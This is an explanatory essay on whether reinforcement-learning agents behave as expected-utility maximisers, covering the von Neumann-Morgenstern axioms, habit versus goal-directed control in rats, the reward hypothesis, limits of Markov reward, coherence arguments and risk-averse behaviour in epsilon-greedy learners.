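# Do agents trained by reward maximise expected utility?

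## Expected utility, reward and habit

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, an agent assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. Reinforcement learning trains artificial agents by scoring what they do with a number, the reward, which an algorithm uses to change how they will act in future. The two subjects share much of their mathematics, and people who build agents tend to treat them as the same. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) calls expected utility the "de facto theory of rationality" in artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning. This makes it easy to assume that an agent trained by reward must be an expected utility maximiser, with the reward as its utility.

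The assumption that agents trained by reward maximise expected utility combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false. Anyone inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour needs to know which are true. The concepts for distinguishing these claims come from economics and the psychology of habit.

### Preferences over lotteries

Decision theorists start from preference. An agent prefers B to A if it ranks B above A, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. Some economists, following Paul Samuelson, have wanted to define preference as only a tendency to choose, while others treat choice as evidence of an underlying preference. A machine's choices are usually the first evidence anyone has of its preferences.

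The ranking covers lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery, in the technical sense, is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, so an operation with a 99% success rate is a lottery just as a bet on roulette is. (A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome.) A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery L is the probability-weighted sum of those numbers:

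EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on.

Expected utility depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If walking dry and unencumbered has a utility of 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. So knowing only how an agent ranks outcomes is not enough to predict what it will do under risk.

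In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such numbers exist. They put conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries. In the version that Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, presents, the four main ones are these:

1. Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
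2. Transitivity. If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
3. Continuity. If the agent prefers B to A and C to B, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between getting B for sure and a gamble between A and C.
4. Independence. If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it keeps that order when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

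Stefánsson separately lists a fifth condition, that two lotteries are equally good if each outcome has the same probability in both, however many stages of chance each lottery involves.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change how the lotteries rank.

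The proof also shows how to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. We assign an apple a utility of 1 and a citrus fruit a utility of 0, then offer the person a choice between a banana for certain and a gamble that gives either an apple or a citrus fruit. We raise the chance of an apple until the person is indifferent. If that happens at 75%, the banana has a utility of 0.75.

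Two agents can both maximise expected utility and still choose differently if their utility functions have different shapes. For example, each might be offered a choice between 4 units of something for sure and a 50% chance of 10 units, otherwise nothing. An agent with linear utility, u(x) = x, values the sure option at 4 and the gamble at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it gambles. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount values the sure option at √4 = 2 and the gamble at 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, so it takes the sure 4 units. This second agent would give up the gamble for any sure amount above 2.5 units, since √2.5 is also about 1.58. Economists call this risk aversion and represent it with a utility curve that flattens as the amount grows.

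Each axiom has its critics. The best-known defence is of transitivity. An agent that would swap A for B, swap B for C and then pay to swap C for A ends up with A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the process. Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is death, though people who say they would accept no risk of dying for £10 will cross a road to pick up a £10 note. Completeness applies even to comparisons that no agent will ever face. But when the evidence is observed choice, completeness is satisfied almost automatically, because the observer defines whatever the agent picked as the thing it preferred, a point Stefánsson credits to the economist Itzhak Gilboa. Any test based on observed choice is therefore mainly a test of the other axioms.

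The axioms of expected utility rule out some choices that people actually make, as a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais shows. In one version, someone first chooses between £2,400 for certain and a draw from 34 tickets, of which 33 pay £2,500 and one pays nothing. The same person then chooses between two draws from 100 tickets, one in which 34 tickets pay £2,400 and one in which 33 pay £2,500. The remaining tickets pay nothing. Many people take the certain £2,400 in the first choice and the chance of £2,500 in the second. This pair of choices violates the independence axiom, and no utility function fits both. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first choice implies that 34 × u(2,400) is greater than 33 × u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

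Some philosophers reply that winning nothing is a worse outcome in the first choice, because it comes with the disappointment of having passed up a sure £2,400. Describing the outcome that way removes the contradiction. The reply may well be right about people, but it is risky to use when testing a machine, because an observer who can redescribe the outcomes after seeing the choices can make nearly any behaviour fit. Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimises. The claim that an agent maximises some utility function is therefore testable only if the observer fixes beforehand what counts as an outcome.

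### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning the agent observes a state of its environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state and a reward follows. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, use the example of a robot car crossing an intersection. Its actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and a manoeuvre that looks safe now may lead to a crash a few seconds later. Because consequences arrive late, the quantity that designers care about is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones usually discounted:

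G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to the return. A policy is the rule, now often a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions or action probabilities. The textbook aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

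The formula for expected return has the same form as the one for expected utility, with return in place of utility. Yang and Wang use this similarity to justify reward maximisation by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which they state in terms of a "utility (or, reward) function". But the theorem starts from preferences that already satisfy its axioms and derives a function from them, whereas in reinforcement learning a designer chooses the function first and hopes that training will produce an agent that matches it. The theorem does not guarantee that it will, and even in theory, total reward can represent a set of preferences only under certain conditions.

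The updates that training consists of are simple. One family of methods keeps a stored value for each action in each state. After acting, the algorithm compares the reward with the stored value and moves the value a fraction of the way towards it:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error and α is the learning rate. For example, a program might have two levers, both with a starting value of 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. It presses the left lever and gets a reward of 1, so that lever's value rises to 0.1. A second rewarded press raises it to 0.19, and a third to 0.271. If the program usually picks the action with the higher stored value, it now presses left more often. When a reward comes several steps after the action that led to it, the algorithm moves the value towards the immediate reward plus the discounted stored value of the next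 state. This passes credit for the reward back to the earlier steps.

When this learner chooses between a sure reward of 4 and an even chance of 10, its stored values, after long experience of both options, settle at 4 for the sure reward and hover around 5 for the gamble. It then mostly gambles, like the agent with linear utility. Before it has had that experience, it may choose differently.

Other methods keep no such table and adjust the policy directly. Suppose a policy chooses between pressing left and right by comparing two internal scores, which start equal, so each press has a probability of 50%. It presses left and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, the standard update raises the left score by 0.2 and lowers the right score by 0.2, which raises the probability of pressing left to about 60%. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability more, and a reward of 0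 would have left it unchanged. The reward is a multiplier on the change to the agent. The policy need not contain any record of the reward or aim to obtain it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued from this that reward should not be presumed to be what a trained agent pursues.

All the methods described so far are model-free, meaning that the algorithm neither has nor explicitly learns a model of the environment. Model-based methods have or learn a model of which states follow from which actions and what rewards they bring, and use it to plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compare the two with ways of getting home from work. If a road closes, a planner changes that part of its map and works out a new route at once. A learner that relies on stored values has to relearn them through experience, but it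 decides faster because looking up a value takes less computation than planning.

However, "model-free" describes the training algorithm, not how the trained agent works internally. A large network trained this way could in principle learn to predict the consequences of its actions, if doing so earned reward.

### Habit and goal-directed control

Model-free learning descends from work on animals. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes. He concluded that actions which lead to reward become more likely, and called this the law of effect. The law describes how behaviour changes but not what the animal knows. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets might press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because pressing in that box was rewarded before, without any thought of pellets.

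In the first kind of control, which psychologists call goal-directed, the animal acts on a prediction of the outcome and on how much that outcome is worth to it now. In the second, which is habit-like, the animal acts on associations or stored values learned from past reward, regardless of the outcome's present value. While the pellets stay tasty, the two rats behave alike, so counting lever presses can't tell them apart.

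The devaluation test separates them by making the food worthless after training. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, a study of how drug exposure affects habits in rats, gives a typical procedure. After the rats had learned to press a lever, the experimenters gave them free pellets on each of three days, then immediately injected half of them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other half with harmless saline. A day later, all the rats went back to the lever for ten minutes, but pressing it delivered no food.

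The test is informative because the experimenters withheld the food. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could discover their new value by tasting them and learn afresh to stop, so the result would show how fast it learns. Without pellets, a rat will press less than the saline group only if it connects the lever with pellets and the pellets with being ill. The experimenters then restored the food for a last session to confirm that the poisoned rats had stopped liking it.

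*Stimulus control of habits* reports a clear case of habit. Its rats had learned to press one of two levers depending on which signal was present. Rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets later ate far fewer of them, but in a test without rewards they pressed as much as control rats given saline, and they chose the lever that matched the signal. They pressed less once pressing earned pellets again. An observer who inferred preferences from the unrewarded test alone would have concluded that these rats still wanted the food, though how little they ate suggests they did not.

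The amount of training an animal has had seems to affect whether its behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. According to *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), rats are normally goal-directed after limited practice, and overtraining turns the same response into a habit. Longer training does not always have this effect. Delamater reports in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* that rats trained on a sequence of actions for 20 days were as goal-directed, on an overall measure, as rats trained for 60. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the two kinds of control as probably the ends of a spectrum, so an animal's behaviour need not be wholly one or the other.

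As a useful first approximation, habit corresponds to model-free learning and goal-directed control to model-based planning. Kool and colleagues call something close to this a central tenet of modern theory. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* points out that the match is flawed, because a model-free learner keeps learning from the outcomes it meets and so will eventually adjust to a devalued outcome, only more slowly. The unrewarded session tests whether a learner can adjust before it has met the new outcome, which a model-free learner cannot do.

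### What a utility function describes

The case of the rats shows that "maximises expected utility" can mean two things. It can be an as-if description, meaning only that some function summarises the agent's behaviour, however that behaviour comes about. It can also be a mechanistic claim that something inside the agent predicts outcomes, evaluates them and picks the action accordingly.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports only the claim that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility. It shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented this way, but Stefánsson notes that the numbers need not correspond to anything the agent recognises. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy go further. They argue that if an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, they can also be represented as failing to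 maximise it, by an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. The preferences alone therefore do not determine which representation is true. A defender can answer that having a utility function just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms. That position is consistent, but it gives up any claim about the process that produces the agent's choices.

Either claim can hold without the other. Once its values have settled, the two-lever program chooses much as an expected reward maximiser would, although it doesn't predict what will happen next and only keeps a running average of past rewards. Someone who thinks carefully through the Allais tickets, picturing each prize and the regret of missing it, is predicting and evaluating outcomes, but may still make choices that don't fit any utility function over sums of money.

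The two claims support different forecasts. An as-if description that fits an agent's past choices is a fair guide to similar choices in similar conditions. Forecasting what the agent will do when an outcome loses its value, or when a new route to that outcome opens up, requires knowing something about how it decides. For example, the rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer cared to eat had looked throughout training as if they wanted pellets.

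Reward also differs from utility. A training process assigns a number, the reward, to an agent's behaviour and uses it to change the agent. Utility is a number that represents how the agent currently ranks outcomes. After training, engineers can deploy the agent without computing any reward, and it will still make choices. If those choices are consistent enough, the agent still has a utility function in the as-if sense.

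An agent's utility function can also differ from the reward function it was trained on. Suppose trainers reward an agent with one unit for every point it scores, and the trained agent chooses among gambles as if its utility were the square root of its points. It then prefers a sure 4 points to an even chance of 10 or nothing. This agent maximises expected utility but not expected reward, because the gamble's expected reward is 5. Anyone who assumed that the two functions were the same would mispredict some of the agent's choices from the training code, or infer the wrong reward function from its choices.

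Three questions apply to any agent trained by reward. The first is whether a single utility function fits its choices, given outcomes that the observer described in advance. Testing this requires many choices between lotteries and a search for inconsistencies of the kind Allais identified. If some function does fit, the second question is whether it is the reward that the agent was trained on. Ordinary performance on the training task rarely settles this, because the reward and its rivals tend to rank the same actions highest there, so the agent must be tested in situations where the rankings differ. The third question is whether the agent computes with predicted outcomes or acts on what it has retained from past reward. Behaviour can help answer this if the test is as well designed as the one for rats. If the agent is an artificial network, researchers can also examine its internal workings.

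## When total reward counts as a utility function

The textbook reinforcement learning agent follows a policy with the highest expected return, where return is the reward added up over time. Suppose an outcome is a whole history, meaning everything the agent observes and does from start to finish, and the utility of a history is its return. Then the agent maximises expected utility by definition.

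Every reward function therefore defines a utility function over histories. But an agent can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still have preferences that no ordinary reward function reproduces. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour and usually assumes that one exists.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to be true.

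The argument starts with an agent that ranks histories and lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and the action the agent takes in response. If the ranking satisfies the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives every history h a utility u(h). One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. This always works, but the reward for a step may then depend on everything that came before it, so computing it could require a complete memory of the past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

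To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t added at the front. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, whatever the lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

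The axiom is easiest to follow when γ(t) is 1, which makes each gamble a fair coin toss. Let A be a good meal, B a poor one and t an hour's wait. In the first gamble, heads brings the wait and then the good meal, while tails brings the poor meal at once. In the second, heads brings the wait and then the poor meal, while tails brings the good meal at once. Both gambles carry the same chance of a wait and the same chance of a good meal, and they differ only in which meal the wait delays. The axiom requires the agent not to care about that. If γ(t) is less than 1, the wait also shrinks the difference between the two meals. In terms of utility, the axiom amounts to

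u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The reward function follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Applying this to each step in turn makes the utility of a history a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a Markov reward captures an agent's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. The discount in their theorem can vary from step to step, and the constant γ used in textbooks is a special case.

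Sensible preferences that violate the fifth axiom are easy to find. Suppose an agent values a course of two injections at 10 and a single dose at nothing. Let t be a dose, A another dose and B a day without one. The first gamble gives two doses with probability 1/(1 + γ) and none otherwise, so its expected utility is 10/(1 + γ), which is at least 5. The second gamble always gives exactly one dose, so its expected utility is 0. The agent is therefore not indifferent between the gambles for any γ between 0 and 1. If it still satisfies the other four axioms, it maximises expected utility, but its utility is not a sum of Markov rewards.

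The problem goes away if each observation includes the number of doses so far. A reward of 10 for a dose taken when the count is already one captures the preference exactly. Whether an agent's utility can be a total of rewards therefore depends on how much detail the observer uses to describe each step. Someone who logs each injection but not the running count will find no reward function that fits this agent, and might wrongly conclude that its preferences are inconsistent.

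### Discounts and multipliers

A more permissive condition than Bowling and colleagues' axiom is that the past should not affect how an agent ranks its possible futures. If it prefers one future to another from a given state, it must do so however it reached that state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call this memorylessness and show what it implies. Adding a step t in front of every possible future leaves the agent's ranking of lotteries over those futures unchanged. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. The shift in the zero point is a reward, r(t), and the change of unit is a multiplier, m(t):

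u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h)

The multiplier can be any positive number, including one greater than 1, so a step can make everything after it matter more. Suppose a day off is worth 1 and has a multiplier of 1, while a day of training is worth 0 and has a multiplier of 4. Afterwards the agent gets either a good job worth 2 or a poor one worth 1. A day off followed by the good job has a utility of 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, and training followed by the poor job has a utility of 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. The agent therefore ranks training and the poor job above a day off and the good job, even though it prefers a day off to training when nothing follows and always prefers the good job to the poor one.

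A plain sum of rewards can't produce that ranking, because if both parts are better, their total is always higher. To guarantee a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1. They warn that inverse reinforcement learning may give poor results for agents whose preferences don't satisfy additivity.

The usual practice of applying the same discount at every step is also restrictive. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three paths, where it can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle path and 50 to the high path, along with utilities for several routes that include jumps. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the routes with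 jumps imply utilities of −20 for staying on the middle path and −30 for staying on the high one, instead of 0 and 50, which reverses the order of the two paths.

The reason is that, with a fixed discount, the utility of a short stay determines the utility of an endless one. Once the reward for one more step on the middle path is set at −2, staying there forever must have a utility of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Pitis shows that no other fixed discount below 1 avoids the reversal. The cliff walker's preferences are still consistent with seven axioms that Pitis proposes for rational planning, which include versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Those axioms allow the discount to vary with the state and action, and even to exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

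Pitis also proves that, for an agent with such preferences and an optimal policy, a reward function with a fixed discount can always match the utility of that policy, but it may misrank worse policies. So an observer who infers a reward function from an agent's best behaviour could predict that behaviour perfectly but be wrong about which of two inferior options the agent would choose.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

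Agent designers often start from a task instead of a complete ranking of histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always find a Markov reward that expresses the task. One kind of task they considered is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return and every other policy does worse.

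Their simplest counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. A policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state, so the designer accepts "1 on the left, 2 on the right" and "2 on the left, 1 on the right". (Swapping the names of the two actions in the right-hand state turns this into the task of taking the same action in both.)

To see why no Markov reward works, suppose the agent passes through the left state and then the right one whatever it does. Its return is the reward for its action on the left plus the discounted reward for its action on the right. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of, say, 10, their returns sum to 20. The two unacceptable policies, "1 in both" and "2 in both", use the same four rewards in different pairs, so their returns also sum to 20. Neither return can exceed 10, so both must equal 10. Any reward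 function that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

Abel and colleagues show that such failures are common. They generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no matching reward function. The share of tasks that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both.

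Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to their fifth axiom, which the task violates because the value of an action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. As with the injections, the remedy is to include more of the past in the state. If the right-hand state records the action taken on the left, the task can be expressed by rewarding a different action on the right.

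A single policy, by contrast, is expressible if it picks one action in each state and following it takes the agent through every state. (If the agent never reaches some state, no reward can separate two policies that differ only there.) As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows the policy and −1 otherwise. An observer can therefore fit a reward function to any such policy after the fact, just as with utility functions. A real test requires fixing the reward function beforehand or learning how the agent ranks alternatives it did not choose.

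### Incomparable values, limits and risk

Richer descriptions of the state can repair violations of the fifth axiom, but some goals conflict with the other four. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that anyone who writes down a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They worry most about completeness. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that values such as happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that there may be no common scale for a walk on the beach and a breakfast, yet a reward function has to give each of these a number. They also object that independence excludes some attitudes to risk, as Allais's puzzle shows. They credit the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success and do not reject it, but they want researchers to consider other ways of describing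 goals.

Goals that include a limit can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected damage to £10 or less. Plan A makes 5 deliveries and causes £10 of damage, and plan B makes 10 deliveries and causes £20. Only A is within the limit, so the robot prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays in the depot, with no deliveries and no damage. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and £5 of damage, while plan B averages 5 deliveries and £10. Both are within the limit, so the robot now prefers B. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, because the coin toss mixes both plans with the same alternative in the same proportion.

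Aversion to risk causes a related problem. In another of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is either 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the reward it didn't get the first time, its total is always 1, with zero variance. An agent that scores policies by the mean minus three times the variance gives the first policy 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the second 1, so it prefers the second, which chooses 0 over 1 whenever the first reward was 1. An agent that sees only the present state can't follow this policy because the choice depends on the earlier reward, and no Markov reward makes it the only optimal policy. Adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem in this case. *On the Limitations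 of Markovian Rewards* (2024) treats multi-objective and risk-sensitive goals as two important classes for which designers may find no suitable reward.

A common objection is that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that irrational behaviour does not show that a person's goals are irrational, because someone can pursue a consistent goal badly. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it weakens any inference from behaviour to goals, since an agent that pursues a consistent goal badly may look just like one whose goals are inconsistent.

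### Whether capable agents will satisfy the axioms anyway

Some writers on AI expect these complications to matter less as agents become more capable. They argue that an agent which violates the axioms of expected utility will accept losses it could have avoided. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent, which would not accept such losses, will behave as if it maximised expected utility. This reasoning is known as a coherence argument.

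The best-known illustration is the money pump, the usual argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences: it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each strongly enough to pay £1 for the swap. It starts with A and £10. It trades A and £1 for B, then B and £1 for C, then C and £1 for A. It now has A again but only £7. After three rounds it has A and £1, and one more trade leaves it with B and no money. If it had refused to trade, it would still have A and £10. No utility function fits these preferences, since u(B) would have to exceed u(A), u(C) exceed u(B) and u(A) exceed u(C).

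Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the argument from cases like this that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, but finds the way it fails instructive for modelling such systems. Harris, in a *Summary* of the paper, lists three claims, each open to challenge, that would together let us predict an AI's behaviour: the AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

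The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Exploitation doesn't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness without suffering a sure loss. Suppose an agent can have a seaside holiday with £100 spending money (A), the same holiday with £99 (A−) or a mountain holiday (B). It prefers A to A−, but has no preference between either of these and B. If it were indifferent between A− and B, the extra £1 would make it prefer A to B. It has no such preference, so its preferences are incomplete. No utility function represents them, because B would need the same utility as both A and A−, while A would need a higher utility than A−.

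Such an agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it £1 worse off than if it had kept A. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. It can adopt the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A− and keep B. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, the rule also never requires it to choose against a preference.

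An observer who looked only at single choices could easily miss this, because whatever the agent picks between A and B looks like a preference or a tie. Offering slightly better and slightly worse versions of each option would reveal the gap, as would checking whether the agent's choice between B and A− depends on what it turned down earlier.

This agent can still be described as maximising a utility function over whole histories, including the offers it refused. But any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. We can construct one by assigning a utility of 1 to the history that the agent actually produces and 0 to every other. A robot that only twitches then maximises its utility, and so does the trader's victim if it ranks highest the history in which it pays £10 to end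 up where it started. So if we know only that an agent maximises some utility function of this kind, we can't predict what it will do or even tell whether it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

Defenders of coherence arguments accept much of this. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it overlooks a connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a fuller reply, distinguishing the preferences an agent actually has from those an observer can invent for it. An agent that wants money but keeps paying to go round in circles is incoherent, even if an outsider could describe it as loving the trades. Such an agent is under pressure to revise its preferences, and AI Impacts argues that the revision will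 often change its behaviour. This reply assumes that the agent has preferences apart from its behaviour, which is a mechanistic claim that choices alone can't establish.

Another reply is that training will weaken any tendency to pay for circular trades if it scores agents on later results, such as how much money they have at the end. Cyclic preferences are logically possible, but they are unlikely to survive such training. This is a good reason to expect agents trained on results to behave fairly consistently with respect to those results. However, the prediction comes from what the training scores, and the axioms add little to it. It is also weaker where training applied no pressure. An agent that was never offered cyclic swaps during training may have kept cyclic preferences, because they never lowered its score.

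Money pump arguments also don't support the fifth axiom. The agent that wants two injections violates it without losing anything, because it already has a consistent utility function over histories. An agent can also avoid exploitation without its utility matching its reward. The trader's victim can escape by reversing any one of its three preferences, and which one it reverses determines whether it ranks A, B or C highest. All three rankings protect it equally well, whether or not its trainers intended them.

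## A simple learner that acts as if it disliked risk

An observer can infer the wrong utility function from a learner's choices even when the learner does little more than keep averages. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study a standard program that repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. Nothing in its design refers to risk. Yet when one option gives a fixed reward and another gives a varying reward with the same average, the program comes to choose the fixed one almost every time. An economist watching it might well infer a concave utility function, the flattening curve that represents risk aversion, although the program has no such function.

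### The ε-greedy rule

The program uses a rule called ε-greedy. It records the average payoff so far for each option, or arm. In each round, it picks the arm with the highest average with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks any arm at random. With two arms and ε at 0.1, it picks the arm with the higher average 95% of the time, because half of the random picks also land on that arm.

Designers usually shrink ε over time so that the learner wastes fewer rounds on poor arms, but if ε shrinks too fast, the learner eventually stops exploring. This happens when ε in round t is 1/t², because the exploration probabilities add up to a finite number. When ε is 1/t, they add up to infinity and the learner keeps returning to every arm.

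Haupt and Narayanan's theorem makes three assumptions:

- One arm pays a fixed amount, and no other arm has a higher average payoff.
- The payoffs of every other arm are continuous and symmetric, so they are as likely to fall a given distance above the mean as below it.
- ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum is infinite.

The probability of choosing the fixed arm approaches 1. The learner gives up arms with a lower average reward, as expected, but also arms with an equal average. An expected-reward maximiser would be indifferent between these and the fixed arm. Ortega and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational agent ignores differences in the variance of utility when expected utilities are equal.

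But when two arms have exactly the same expected reward, an agent that maximises expected reward can choose either, including the safe one every time. Better evidence comes from cases where the risky arm gives slightly more reward on average, which Haupt and Narayanan examined in simulations.

### Why a bad start lasts

Suppose the safe arm always pays 0 and the risky arm pays a random amount between −1 and 1, with every amount equally likely. For now, ε stays at 0.1. If the first risky payoff is 0.6, the risky arm looks better and the learner picks it in 19 rounds out of 20. The risky arm's true mean is 0, so further payoffs soon pull the learner's average for that arm down, often below zero.

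If the first risky payoff is −0.6, the safe arm looks better. The learner then tries the risky arm only when exploring, so the next try takes 20 rounds on average to arrive. If that second payoff is 0.4, the risky arm's average is still −0.1, and the learner waits about another 20 rounds. Because it corrects overestimates quickly and underestimates slowly, it is more likely to be underestimating the risky arm at any given time. The average wait grows as ε shrinks, reaching 200 rounds when ε is 0.01.

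The proof tracks the running total of the risky arm's payoffs. When the total is positive, the learner prefers the risky arm, so the total changes in nearly every round. When it is negative, it hardly changes at all. Late in the process, the total has almost certainly not crossed zero for a long time. If it has been positive all that time, it must have stayed above zero through a great many payoffs. The chance of that is about 1/√(πn) for n payoffs, which is 6% for 100 payoffs and 0.6% for 10,000. A negative total is much more likely to have lasted that long, because the learner has added few payoffs to it.

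The learner can favour the safe arm even when its final estimate for the risky arm is nearly correct. Exploration never stops entirely, so the risky arm's average converges to 0. But ε-greedy favours the arm with the higher average, however small the difference, so it chooses the safe arm just as reliably when the risky arm's estimate is −0.001 as when it is −0.6.

Researchers who study human learning call this the hot stove effect. According to *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, the name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect appears even if the learner only samples an option less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it altogether.

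In Denrell's example, a learner observes two payoffs from an option with a true mean of 0. If their average is positive, it collects ten more payoffs; otherwise it collects one more. After a start that averages 1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. After a start that averages −1, it is −2/3. The two starts are equally likely, but later payoffs dilute the bad one less. If the payoffs follow a normal distribution, the expected final average is −0.14 with a standard deviation of 1 and −0.71 with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the learner therefore underestimates more variable options by more. It calculates each average correctly, and the bias comes entirely from letting the first two payoffs determine how many more it collects.

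### What an observer would infer

Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that the effect doesn't depend much on the theorem's assumptions. It persisted when the risky rewards were distributed asymmetrically and when the safe arm gave a reward other than 0. When no arm was completely safe, the learner still favoured the less variable arms, but not exclusively.

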